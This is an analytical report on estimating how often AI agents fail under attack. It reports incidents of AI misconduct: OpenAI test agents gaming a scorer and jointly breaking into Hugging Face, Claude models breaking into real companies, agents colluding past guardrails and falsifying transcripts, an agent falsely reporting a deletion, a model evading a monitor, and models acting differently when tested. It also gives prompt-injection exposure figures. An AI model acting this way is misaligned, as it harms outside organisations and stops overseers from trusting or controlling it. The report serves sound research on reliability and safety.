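Scan results also don't estimate how well a real attacker would do, because customers help the scanner. They give it login details and background such as the company's services and competitors, and may have to add its address to an approved list so that their defences let it through. An outsider might need weeks to get the same access to an internal system, or might never get it. But a skilled attacker could find weaknesses that a general-purpose scanner misses.

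A criminal also usually wants one particular failure, whereas Zscaler measures the time to the first critical failure of any kind. Someone who wants the payments agent to send money gains nothing if the document reader gives a biased answer in the first minute. Suppose there are ten kinds of critical failure, each occurring independently at the same constant rate. If the median time to the first failure of any kind is 16 minutes, the median time to a given kind is 160 minutes.

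### What speaks for the scans

Zscaler's basic warning is still reasonable. It tested systems that companies had built for their own use, with their own data and instructions, and laboratory researchers rarely have access to such systems. Privacy and phishing failures were common even though they ranked below bias. If a third of privacy attacks work, an attacker with the same access needs little skill or patience. The results also support Zscaler's advice to test systems repeatedly, since at every company an automated scan found something that the scan's operators considered serious.

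Zscaler has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the scanning software and products that protect AI systems, and its press release for the report promotes those products. The figures may still be accurate, but this interest is a good reason to want the definitions and raw times, which Zscaler has not published with them.

Clock time can be a useful measure when its start and end are clear. Kiteworks' *An Alignment Researcher Could Not Stop Her Own AI Agent* quotes a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which reports that criminal intrusions have an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes, measured from when intruders first gain access to when they move to other parts of the network. Because the figure comes from real attacks, a security team that takes an hour to respond knows it will often be too late. For a scan, the number of attacks before the first failure would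 be more informative than the number of minutes, ideally with a separate count for each kind of failure.

### How the claim grew

The wording changes even within the report. The case study gives a median time to first critical failure, but the key findings describe most systems as "breached" in 16 minutes. In its press release, Zscaler (2026) described 90% of systems as "compromised" in under 90 minutes. Few people would call an off-topic answer a breach, though it might count as a failure.

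Some journalists stayed close to the case study. CIO Dive, for example, wrote of a "first major failure" and mentioned the 25 companies and the biased and off-topic answers. TechRadar's *How secure is your business really?* said that attackers could breach whole businesses, rather than AI systems, in under two hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%* reported critical vulnerabilities in all AI systems "observed". A reader could easily connect this with the nearly one trillion AI transactions that Zscaler monitored for the rest of its report, but those transactions had nothing to do with the scans.

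Later in the year, Zscaler itself applied the number to a different kind of attack. Its *Frontier AI Readiness Report* (2026) describes a seven-step attack on a company network, from a scan of the company's internet-facing equipment to the theft of data. The report lists 16 minutes as the total time from first scan to theft, but that figure is the median time to an AI system's first critical failure. The report contains no timings for the seven steps.

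The assessments behind that second report were also a separate exercise, which Zscaler advertised as 90 days of work at dozens of companies. They covered which systems were reachable from the internet and how the companies had configured their security controls. Zscaler states that it didn't apply frontier AI models to the companies' environments and tested the models on its own infrastructure first.

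By July, *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) had merged the two exercises. It reported that Zscaler had spent 90 days using frontier models against real companies, with a median of 16 minutes to the first critical failure. Six months earlier, that figure had described attacks on AI systems, not attacks by AI systems on companies. The article's summary line also says that frontier AI exploited weaknesses "in as little as 16 minutes", which misstates the median as a minimum.

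### Two other commercial assessments

A second widely reported figure, that only 11% of AI agents are secure enough, comes from the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents led by the security company Adversa AI. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) called the review independent, although Adversa works in the market it assessed. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claimed in its headline that only 11% survive "a single hostile document".

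Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a scoring method based on published evidence, such as product documentation and known vulnerabilities, rather than live attacks. Reviewers assume each agent's default settings and rate how exposed it is (*A*, 1 to 10), how much damage it could do if compromised (*B*, 1 to 10) and how good its defences are (*D*, 0 to 15). The 11% are agents with *A* of at least 5 and *D* of at least 7. Well-defended agents with little exposure belong to another group, so the share with adequate defences could be higher than 11%.

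The three ratings also produce an overall score:

AIRQ = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5).

When *D* is 7, the score equals *B*, so an agent with a damage rating of 8 scores 8, which Adversa classes as minimal risk. If its developer cut the damage rating to 2 and changed nothing else, the score would fall to 2, in the critical-risk band. Adversa intends the score to reward capable agents that have matching defences, but a buyer who reads it as a safety rating could choose the more dangerous product.

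Published research that demonstrates an attack on a particular agent also raises that agent's exposure rating, so a heavily studied agent can look worse than an obscure one with the same weaknesses. AIRQ is a reasonable checklist of questions to ask a supplier, but it contains no failure rate or time to failure.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures how often attacks on AI models succeed. The security company took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added malicious content based on attacks its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, so a successful attack is closer to what most people would call a breach than an off-topic answer is. Success rates against 22 models ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, and averaged 34.9% over the first 21 models tested.

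PromptArmor ran each case five times and gives a margin of error of about 7 points for models near 50%. The published percentages all fit 210 runs per model, or 42 cases run five times each. That margin is about right if the 210 runs are independent. If the five runs of a case always ended the same way, the margin would be about 15 points, which would make the order of the middle models uncertain but would not erase the gap between the top and bottom.

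These tests use artificial tasks and leave out the filters and approval steps that a company might add. But the differences between models are a reason to expect Zscaler's results to become outdated quickly. Zscaler ran its scans before the newest of these models came out, and a company that has since changed its model could now have a very different failure rate, even if the rest of its system is the same.

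## Open trials and real incidents

Zscaler published many failure rates but few details about any single failure. In open trials and real incidents, investigators can often reconstruct what happened step by step, but they can't say how often to expect it again.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers set up six AI agents in February 2026 and invited colleagues to try to break them. The agents ran continuously on separate virtual machines. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, a memory that lasted between conversations and almost unrestricted control of its machine. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers, and found at least ten significant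 security breaches.

One agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another refused one request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked again later, so a test with a single attempt would have recorded that agent as safe. In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox. A judge that relied on the agent's report would have scored the deletion as a success.

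Most of the cases involve people talking to one agent at a time, although Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another. Some failures occurred without an attacker. One agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects kept breaking off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attribute to the company hosting the model. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people had to help the agents through much of their setup. The agents were therefore unreliable even without an attack, but nobody measured how often they failed under those conditions.

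Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. Their ten breaches among six agents in two weeks work out to almost one per agent per week, a rate that means little because nobody fixed the number of attempts and the researchers could build on one another's ideas. The team also upgraded the agents' software partway through, so later attacks targeted a slightly different system.

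The published cases don't give a reliable failure rate either. The paper presents 11 cases in which the agents failed and five in which they didn't, which would make the rate 69%. The *Agents of Chaos* website sorts the same 16 cases into eight harmful, four "community" and four defensive ones, which would make it 50%. Both figures depend on which cases the researchers chose to write up, and the researchers reported only some of the attacks that failed.

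Even in a small set of attempts, the failure rate can depend on what counts as a failure. A researcher tried four times to make agents run endlessly. The first attempt ended cleanly after a few minutes. The second left two background programs running with no stopping point. The third produced a confused conversation that ended by itself after about six minutes. The fourth started an exchange between two agents that went on for at least nine days. The attack worked once in four attempts if only an endless conversation counts as a failure, and at least twice if any process without a stopping point counts.

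### When nobody attacks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments in which most of the failures arose without an attacker.

| Experiment | Agents | Length of each run | Attacker | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a computer game | 10 to 80 | 12 hours | None | Two older models left most of their proposed code changes unmerged |
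| Setting prices | 3 to 8 | Several rounds | None | Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round |
| Choosing between two options | 4 | One discussion and vote | None | Most groups missed the better option |
| Rewriting one program in three different languages | 3 | 4 hours | None | Agents sabotaged one another's work |
| Acting on reports from others | 1, with 4 scripted sources | 10 to 15 decisions | One source that lied | Agents made worse decisions as the source lied more often |

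In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anyone who saw only the traffic could have mistaken it for a deliberate attempt to overload the system. Anthropic traces such failures partly to how alike the agents are. When 30 copies of one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

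The voting experiment shows how badly a group can choose when its members fail to share what they know. Each agent had only some of the facts, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Because the weaker groups usually chose wrongly even without a liar, a wrong choice by one with a liar planted in it would usually not be the liar's fault.

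Anthropic ran the programming conflict 120 times per model, enough to report rates for that scenario. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In some of the Mythos runs, though, one agent locked the others out before the truce. A table of final outcomes counts these runs as successes, whereas a survival curve would record a failure at the moment of the lockout.

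The rates also apply only when someone has given three agents incompatible instructions. Anthropic based the scenario on behaviour it had seen in real use, but doesn't report how often companies create such conflicts. If one deployment in a thousand contained such a conflict, even a model that always fought over it would cause trouble in only 0.1% of deployments.

Longer trials leave more time for slow changes in behaviour. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, argue that tests lasting minutes or hours don't match systems that run for weeks or months. Their company, Emergence AI, filled five simulated worlds with ten agents each and left them alone for just over two weeks, according to Desmarais (2026). Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Nobody attacked the worlds. Angelo reported in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude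 was the safest* (2026) that the world run by Grok had about 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's was the safest.

Each model's world provides only one observation for comparing models. The ten agents in a world react to one another, so their actions aren't independent, and one early theft could have set off many of the 180 crimes. A second Grok world might have collapsed in the same way or settled down, and a single run can't show which is more likely. Verdict reports that agents which had followed the rules among copies of themselves began to break them in the mixed world, so even a reliable failure rate for one model might not apply when it runs alongside others.

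Emergence AI ran eight more simulations, published in September 2026, on how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. Eight runs can show that collusion happens but are too few to establish how common it is. Even if the agents had colluded in all eight, and the runs were independent, the true rate in similar simulations could be as low as about 69% at 95% confidence.

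Rule-breaking can also spread through a group without outside help. Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and forbade them to cheat. Import AI (2026) reports that some agents learned to cheat anyway and that the cheating spread quickly through the group. Other agents tried to counter the cheating but had no tools to stop it. Unlike in the studies of simulated offices, which measured how an attacker's text spreads, the agents came up with the harmful idea themselves.

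### The agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone on one task, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

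No outsider attacked OpenAI's agents. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, a fault that ExploitGym's developers estimate affects 30–40% of its targets. The agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer instead, and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

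The share of agents that "failed" depends on which agents go into the denominator.

| Agents counted | Joined the attack | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the message board for at least four hours before the attack | More than 480 | 533 | Over 90% |
| On the message board at any time | About 700 | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Launched on the test | About 700 | Tens of thousands | Under 4%, if at least 20,000 |

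These shares don't measure how likely an agent working alone is to attack another company. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, a second reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined in. Because the 700 decisions to join have a common origin, they are much closer to one failure than to 700 separate ones.

The incident's most important lesson for measurement is that trials that looked independent were not. OpenAI's agents ran in separate containers, but they all downloaded software through the same internal service and could leave messages there. If each pair of agents had a correlation of only 0.1, the earlier formula for correlated groups implies that 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding more agents could never raise that number above ten.

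A forecast that treated the agents as independent would have badly underestimated the risk. Just before the attack began, none of the 533 agents on the board had taken part in it. For 533 independent trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate. Once the attack started, more than 90% of those agents quickly joined. Each agent's risk of joining depended on what the others had discovered, so it could stay near zero for days and then jump for all of them at once.

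The time to failure in this incident depends on the starting point. According to OpenAI, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, 60 days later. The message board that agents used in the attack dates from the evening of 8 July, less than three days before the break-in. Both starting points are reasonable, but one incident is not enough to estimate a distribution of times to failure from either.

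METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, involving Claude Mythos. The foundation also points out that there is currently no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents tried to report or stop the others. Having many agents that can see a problem therefore does not provide equally many separate chances that one will report it.

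The records also have weaknesses. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain entries that agents deliberately falsified, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR's investigators could read only a fraction of the material themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several of its errors and expect that they missed others. The broad counts are probably sound because the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them, but claims about why agents joined call for more caution.

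### Seven runs out of how many?

After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic found failures in its own tests. In a September 2026 assessment, it describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

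Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Each run involved a single Claude instance, so these were not multi-agent failures, but they are useful here because Anthropic published how many transcripts it searched.

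*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in about 23,500. The search had missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, involving seven runs in total, or one in about 69 million. It found no others of similar severity.

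The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, but the models had not become any safer. Most of the added transcripts came from work that gave the models little chance to attack anyone, such as tests unrelated to hacking. A more useful denominator would be the number of hacking exercises that had an open connection, which Anthropic's two totals don't provide. The break-in rate would be one in ten if there were 70 such runs, and one in 10,000 if there were 70,000.

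The numerator is also uncertain, because it could be seven runs, four incidents or one faulty working arrangement, depending on the purpose of the count. Four of the seven runs repeated one exercise against one company, and a single outside partner built the exercises behind all four incidents.

Anthropic also ran experiments based on the incidents. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, and in July Anthropic took this as tentative evidence that newer models respond better. But when researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it seems to have stopped in the original run by luck.

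In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These failure rates are based on a known number of runs, but they apply to the simulation, and models may behave differently when tested. Reruns can show how dangerous it is to accidentally connect a hacking exercise to the internet, but not how often companies do so.

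### What one case can establish

Shapira and colleagues say of their own method that one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes a great deal of evidence. For the same reason, nobody can reasonably assume after July 2026 that agents in separate containers are unable to communicate.

A detailed case also shows how the failure happened. At OpenAI, agents with impossible tasks shared a software service, found one another through it, came across exposed passwords and shared what they learned. The company that runs the four payment agents can check its own system for similar conditions, such as supposedly separate sessions that all write to one folder. Fixing that would be worthwhile even if the company didn't know how often such conditions combine to cause a disaster.

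Investigators can get the chain of events wrong. Shapira and colleagues designed their looping test after two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange and an alarmed owner shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. If the researchers had stopped investigating at the shutdown, they might have reported a failure that never occurred.

The explanation for an incident can change even when the facts are not in dispute. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). By September, it had concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly. A database that sorted incidents by cause would have moved all three to a different category within six weeks. Trends in such categories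 are therefore weaker evidence than the number of incidents, which is also hard to interpret.

### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Suppose that *N* systems are at risk, a share *r* of them fail during a year, and people detect and disclose a share *q* of the failures. The expected number of reported cases is

*N* × *r* × *q*.

Someone who knows only the number of reports can't work out *r*. Ten reports could mean any of the following.

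| Systems at risk | Share of failures that become public | Failures implied by 10 reports | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 20 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 200 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

Both missing numbers are very uncertain for multi-agent systems. Companies don't have to register their agent teams, so nobody has a good estimate of *N*, the number of such systems. Even a good estimate would group together systems with very different access and exposure, such as a meeting scheduler and a team that can move money.

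The share of failures that become public is probably small, and it varies with the kind of failure. In its July review, Anthropic reported that neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the break-in. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed its own incident on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its side. Disruptive failures are easier to spot. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, and its staff traced the activity to agents using a message board but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI responded much more strongly to an outage about a week later.

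Detection can also miss the most worrying cases. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A record that depends on such monitors would leave out failures that the model justifies persuasively.

The number of reported incidents also depends on whether companies look for them and disclose them. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published an incident, so one report led directly to several more. A rise in reported cases during the summer of 2026 could therefore partly reflect more searching. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will look worse than one that never checks. Victims and suppliers may have legal or commercial reasons to keep quiet,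 and if a company blames a stolen payment on a careless employee, the theft won't be recorded as an AI failure.

Anthropic's larger scan found all four known incidents again, which gives some idea of how much it misses. If it had a 50% chance of catching each incident independently, it would have caught all four only about 6% of the time, so its true detection rate is probably above 50%. This is modest evidence that few similar incidents remain in the transcripts it searched. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had adjusted the scan using the known cases, and it doesn't apply to failures that leave none of the signs the scan looked for.

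The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. To calculate a failure rate from such a log, companies would also have to record how many systems ran without failing, how long they ran, what they could access and how carefully anyone checked them.

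## From laboratory results to deployed systems

Until companies keep such a log, anyone estimating how often a deployed system will fail has to start from a laboratory rate and adjust it for differences between the test and real use. Some of these differences raise the failure rate, some lower it, and some can do either. The biggest adjustment is usually for exposure.

### One laboratory rate, three times to failure

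Suppose the payment system's document reader opens 20,000 outside documents a day, one in 100,000 of them carries an attack, and 5% of attacks succeed. The system then meets an attack every five days on average, and one attack in twenty gets through, so the mean time to failure is 100 days. With *D* documents a day, a share *e* of them hostile and a success rate *p*, the mean time to failure in days is

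1 / (*D* × *e* × *p*).

The table also includes a system that receives one hostile document in every 1,000, and one that faces an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts a day.

| Exposure | Attacks per day | Mean time to failure | Chance of failure in the first day | Chance of failure in the first 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 document in 100,000 | 0.2 | 100 days | 1% | 26% |
| 1 document in 1,000 | 20 | 1 day | 64% | almost 100% |
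| Determined attacker | 100 | about 5 hours | 99.4% | almost 100% |

Every row has the same agents and the same laboratory rate of 5%, so a company that knows only that rate can't tell whether to expect a failure in hours or in months.

The calculation relies on two assumptions that are usually wrong: that every attack is as likely to succeed as those in the test, and that the deployed system is the same as the one tested in the laboratory.

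### How often attacks arrive

The best public evidence on exposure comes from the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The researchers then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject, which left 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, a system that read 20,000 random pages a day would encounter an injection roughly every six days.

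Most of these injections would do a company little harm. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Many others come from site owners who want to stop AI systems from copying their content or to detect bots. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, but only 13, on ten pages, were attempts to steal data. Even if all ten pages came from the Common Crawl sample, they would make up one page in 120 million. At that rate, the same system would encounter such a page about every 16 years and, at a 5% success rate, lose data to one about every 330 years.

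The 330-year figure is unreliable for real systems because they don't read random pages. The 9,676 affected pages belonged to only 285 of almost 25 million hosts (roughly, websites). Injections were rarer on the most popular sites and more common on some kinds of site, such as job listings. A system that reads the same few hundred sites might never encounter an injection, or might encounter the same one repeatedly. Injections also tend to persist. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

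The search also couldn't find injections in images, in disguised wording, behind login pages or on sites that show them only to AI agents, so one in 124,000 is a lower limit for the web. That rate is a poor guide to attacks through email and invoices, which an attacker can send straight to a chosen company.

Exposure also changes over time. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google reports that malicious injections in Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If they kept growing at that pace for a year, they would roughly triple, and a mean time to failure of 100 days would fall to about 33 days even if the system did not change. Two snapshots are weak evidence of a trend, but the increase between them is a good reason to measure exposure more than once.

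### Skill and persistence

Attackers on the open web are much less skilled than those in most laboratory tests. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they collected. Google saw mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, and few signs that attackers were using the stronger data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 such injections, each worded differently, by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. Closed-source models followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%. At a success rate of 0.6% and one injection per 124,000 pages, the mean time to failure in the example would be about 1,000 days. That figure is rough because the success rate gives a rare injection the same weight as one that appears on thousands of pages.

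In the same experiment, models followed 3.9% of injections when they received a page as plain text, but 1.1% when they received its HTML, which can reveal that a sentence is invisible to human readers. A company that converts pages to plain text could therefore have a higher failure rate than a laboratory that doesn't. However, part of the gap is due to errors rather than resistance, since about 20% of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly because the pages were too long for the model.

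A determined attacker raises the rate, as the tests with large attack budgets showed. But the 99.4% in the table holds only if the attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps repeating one attack.

A company needs separate estimates of the failure rates from background attacks and targeted ones, and should add the two. Suppose background attacks alone would cause a failure every 1,000 days on average, and a determined attacker who nearly always succeeds appears about once a year. The combined mean time to failure is then about 270 days. Targeted attacks cause almost three-quarters of the failures, so a better measurement of the background rate would hardly change the forecast.

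### Permissions, tools and human approval

Companies often give their agents less freedom than researchers do, which should lower the failure rate. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in pilot or regular use and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the surveyed systems, agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with a fixed structure instead of letting agents plan freely.

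The teams also limited the damage a mistake could cause. One agent that investigates software outages can only write reports for engineers and can't change the live system. Other teams run an agent's changes in a sandbox and check them before they take effect, or give the agent only the access rights of the employee using it.

How much these limits help depends on the attacker's goal. An agent without write access can't transfer money, but it can still give a false account number to the person who makes the transfer. It may also be able to leak information, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data. If a benchmark counts only harmful actions, its rate will be too high for a read-only system, though it could be too low if the real danger is a misleading report.

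The survey also represents careful companies better than companies in general. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and the study ended in November 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents' abilities. Personal agents can have far fewer restrictions, as in the OpenClaw configuration files without sandboxes. Pan and colleagues found that teams put correct results ahead of security and relied mostly on general limits, such as read-only access, to keep their systems secure.

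Most laboratory tests leave out the person who approves an agent's actions. If a system's mean time to failure is 100 days without an approver, it becomes 1,000 days with one who catches 90% of fraudulent payments, or 200 days with one who catches half. Pan and colleagues describe mandatory approval at critical steps in systems that serve outside customers, but did not measure how many attacks it stops.

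There are two reasons to expect less than 90%. In the first row of the table, a fraudulent payment reaches the approver once every 100 days. Someone who approves 50 payments a day would see about 5,000 genuine ones for each fraud, and might easily stop looking closely. Also, an approver who sees only the document reader's summary cannot notice that the account number on the original invoice was different.

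Some teams have experts review only some of the results. A language model gives each result a confidence score, and the experts check the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but a successful attack may produce an answer that also scores high. If experts sampled 5% of the high-scoring results, they would not see 19 out of 20 such answers.

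### Monitoring, repair and changes to the system

Monitoring can lower the failure rate by cutting an attack short. Write *d* for the chance that a failed attempt gets the sender blocked. If attempts are independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds before being blocked is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

An attacker who succeeds in 5% of attempts and can keep trying forever will eventually succeed. If 10% of failed attempts lead to a block, the chance of eventual success falls to 34%, and if 25% do, it falls to 17%. The closed-source models in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment pointed out the injection in 25% of runs, so that detection rate is plausible for crude attacks, but somebody still has to read the warnings and act on them. In six runs, the model recognised the injected instruction and followed it anyway. Blocking also works only against attackers who can't easily change identity.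 Even with the 25% detection rate, a fraudster who used ten different names would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repair usually helps too, but each repair tends to help less than the one before, because the faults that cause the most failures show up early. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from the testing of a military-style command and control system, whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time. After 130 failures it was 1,054, less than four times as long, but reaching that point had taken almost twelve times as much testing.

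Attackers make this pattern worse because they search for faults that ordinary use would almost never trigger. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a system's reliability, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

The same is true of a new model or prompt, which can move the failure rate either way. Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the same injection test, so an upgrade could help. But Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break workflows built around the behaviour of older ones, and one team had to keep old models running alongside their replacements. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test cases and relied on user feedback and live comparisons. They would probably notice if an upgrade made their agents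 less useful, but they could miss a rise in the attack success rate because users rarely send poisoned invoices.

A failure rate measured in the laboratory is specific to the version of the system that was tested. If a company changes its model every three months, it will never have a full year of evidence about any one version.

### Longer operation

Even if the hazard stays constant, the chance of at least one failure grows with time. The system in the first row of the table has a 26% chance of failing in its first month and more than a 97% chance of failing in its first year. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of systems. If 1,000 companies ran that system, about ten would have a failure on an average day, although any one company would get through most months without one.

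The hazard may also rise as false records build up in shared memory, which most tests clear before each trial. Short jobs limit this effect only if the memory is cleared between them. False records can still build up when an agent stops for a person every ten steps but writes to the same shared notes for six months.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these adjustments assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but it may not if it can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of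 the three families of closed models.

Those scores measure an ability, but they don't measure whether a model thinks about being tested when nobody asks, or whether it then acts differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests, which inflated their safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. Researchers have also changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this altered safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied by model.

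If a model suspects it is being tested, the measured failure rate could be too low or too high. The model might look harder for a trap and resist an injection it would otherwise follow. It might also take more risks because it believes that nothing in the test is real. Several of the Claude models that broke into real companies had been told they were in a simulation.

A simple formula shows when the bias matters. Let *r* be the share of cases that the model takes for a test, and suppose recognition has the same effect wherever it occurs. The deployed failure rate minus the measured one is then

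(*r* in the test − *r* in deployment) × (failure rate when unaware − failure rate when aware).

Suppose a model recognises 60% of test cases as tests and wrongly suspects a test in 10% of real cases. If attacks succeed 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 8% when it doesn't, the laboratory will measure a 4.4% success rate, but the deployed rate will be 7.4%. The two rates would be the same if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion didn't affect how often attacks succeed.

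The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two sources of suspicion in a model under test, a distinction that concerns the first bracket. Sometimes the task itself makes the model suspicious, as when it offers an unusual chance to do serious harm. The same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, so the test is still a fair sample. The test is a less fair sample when the suspicion comes from its surroundings, such as an obviously invented company or a mailbox with only three emails. Testers can reduce this suspicion by copying the setting of the real system, and can check whether they succeeded by comparing recognition rates on test and real records.

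A model can carry information about whether it is being tested without writing it down, so counting the times it mentions a test isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

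### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester who gets the setting right may still be able to run only 1,000 attacks, while the deployed system will meet 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk in deployment from the smaller test. They estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, rather than just recording whether it does so once. They do this either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Even a query that fails every time in a small test may have a measurable chance of working.

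They then look at how the riskiest query gets worse as the set grows. For many sets of queries, each tenfold increase in size multiplies −ln *p* for the riskiest query by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries works 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will work 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 will work 13% of the time.

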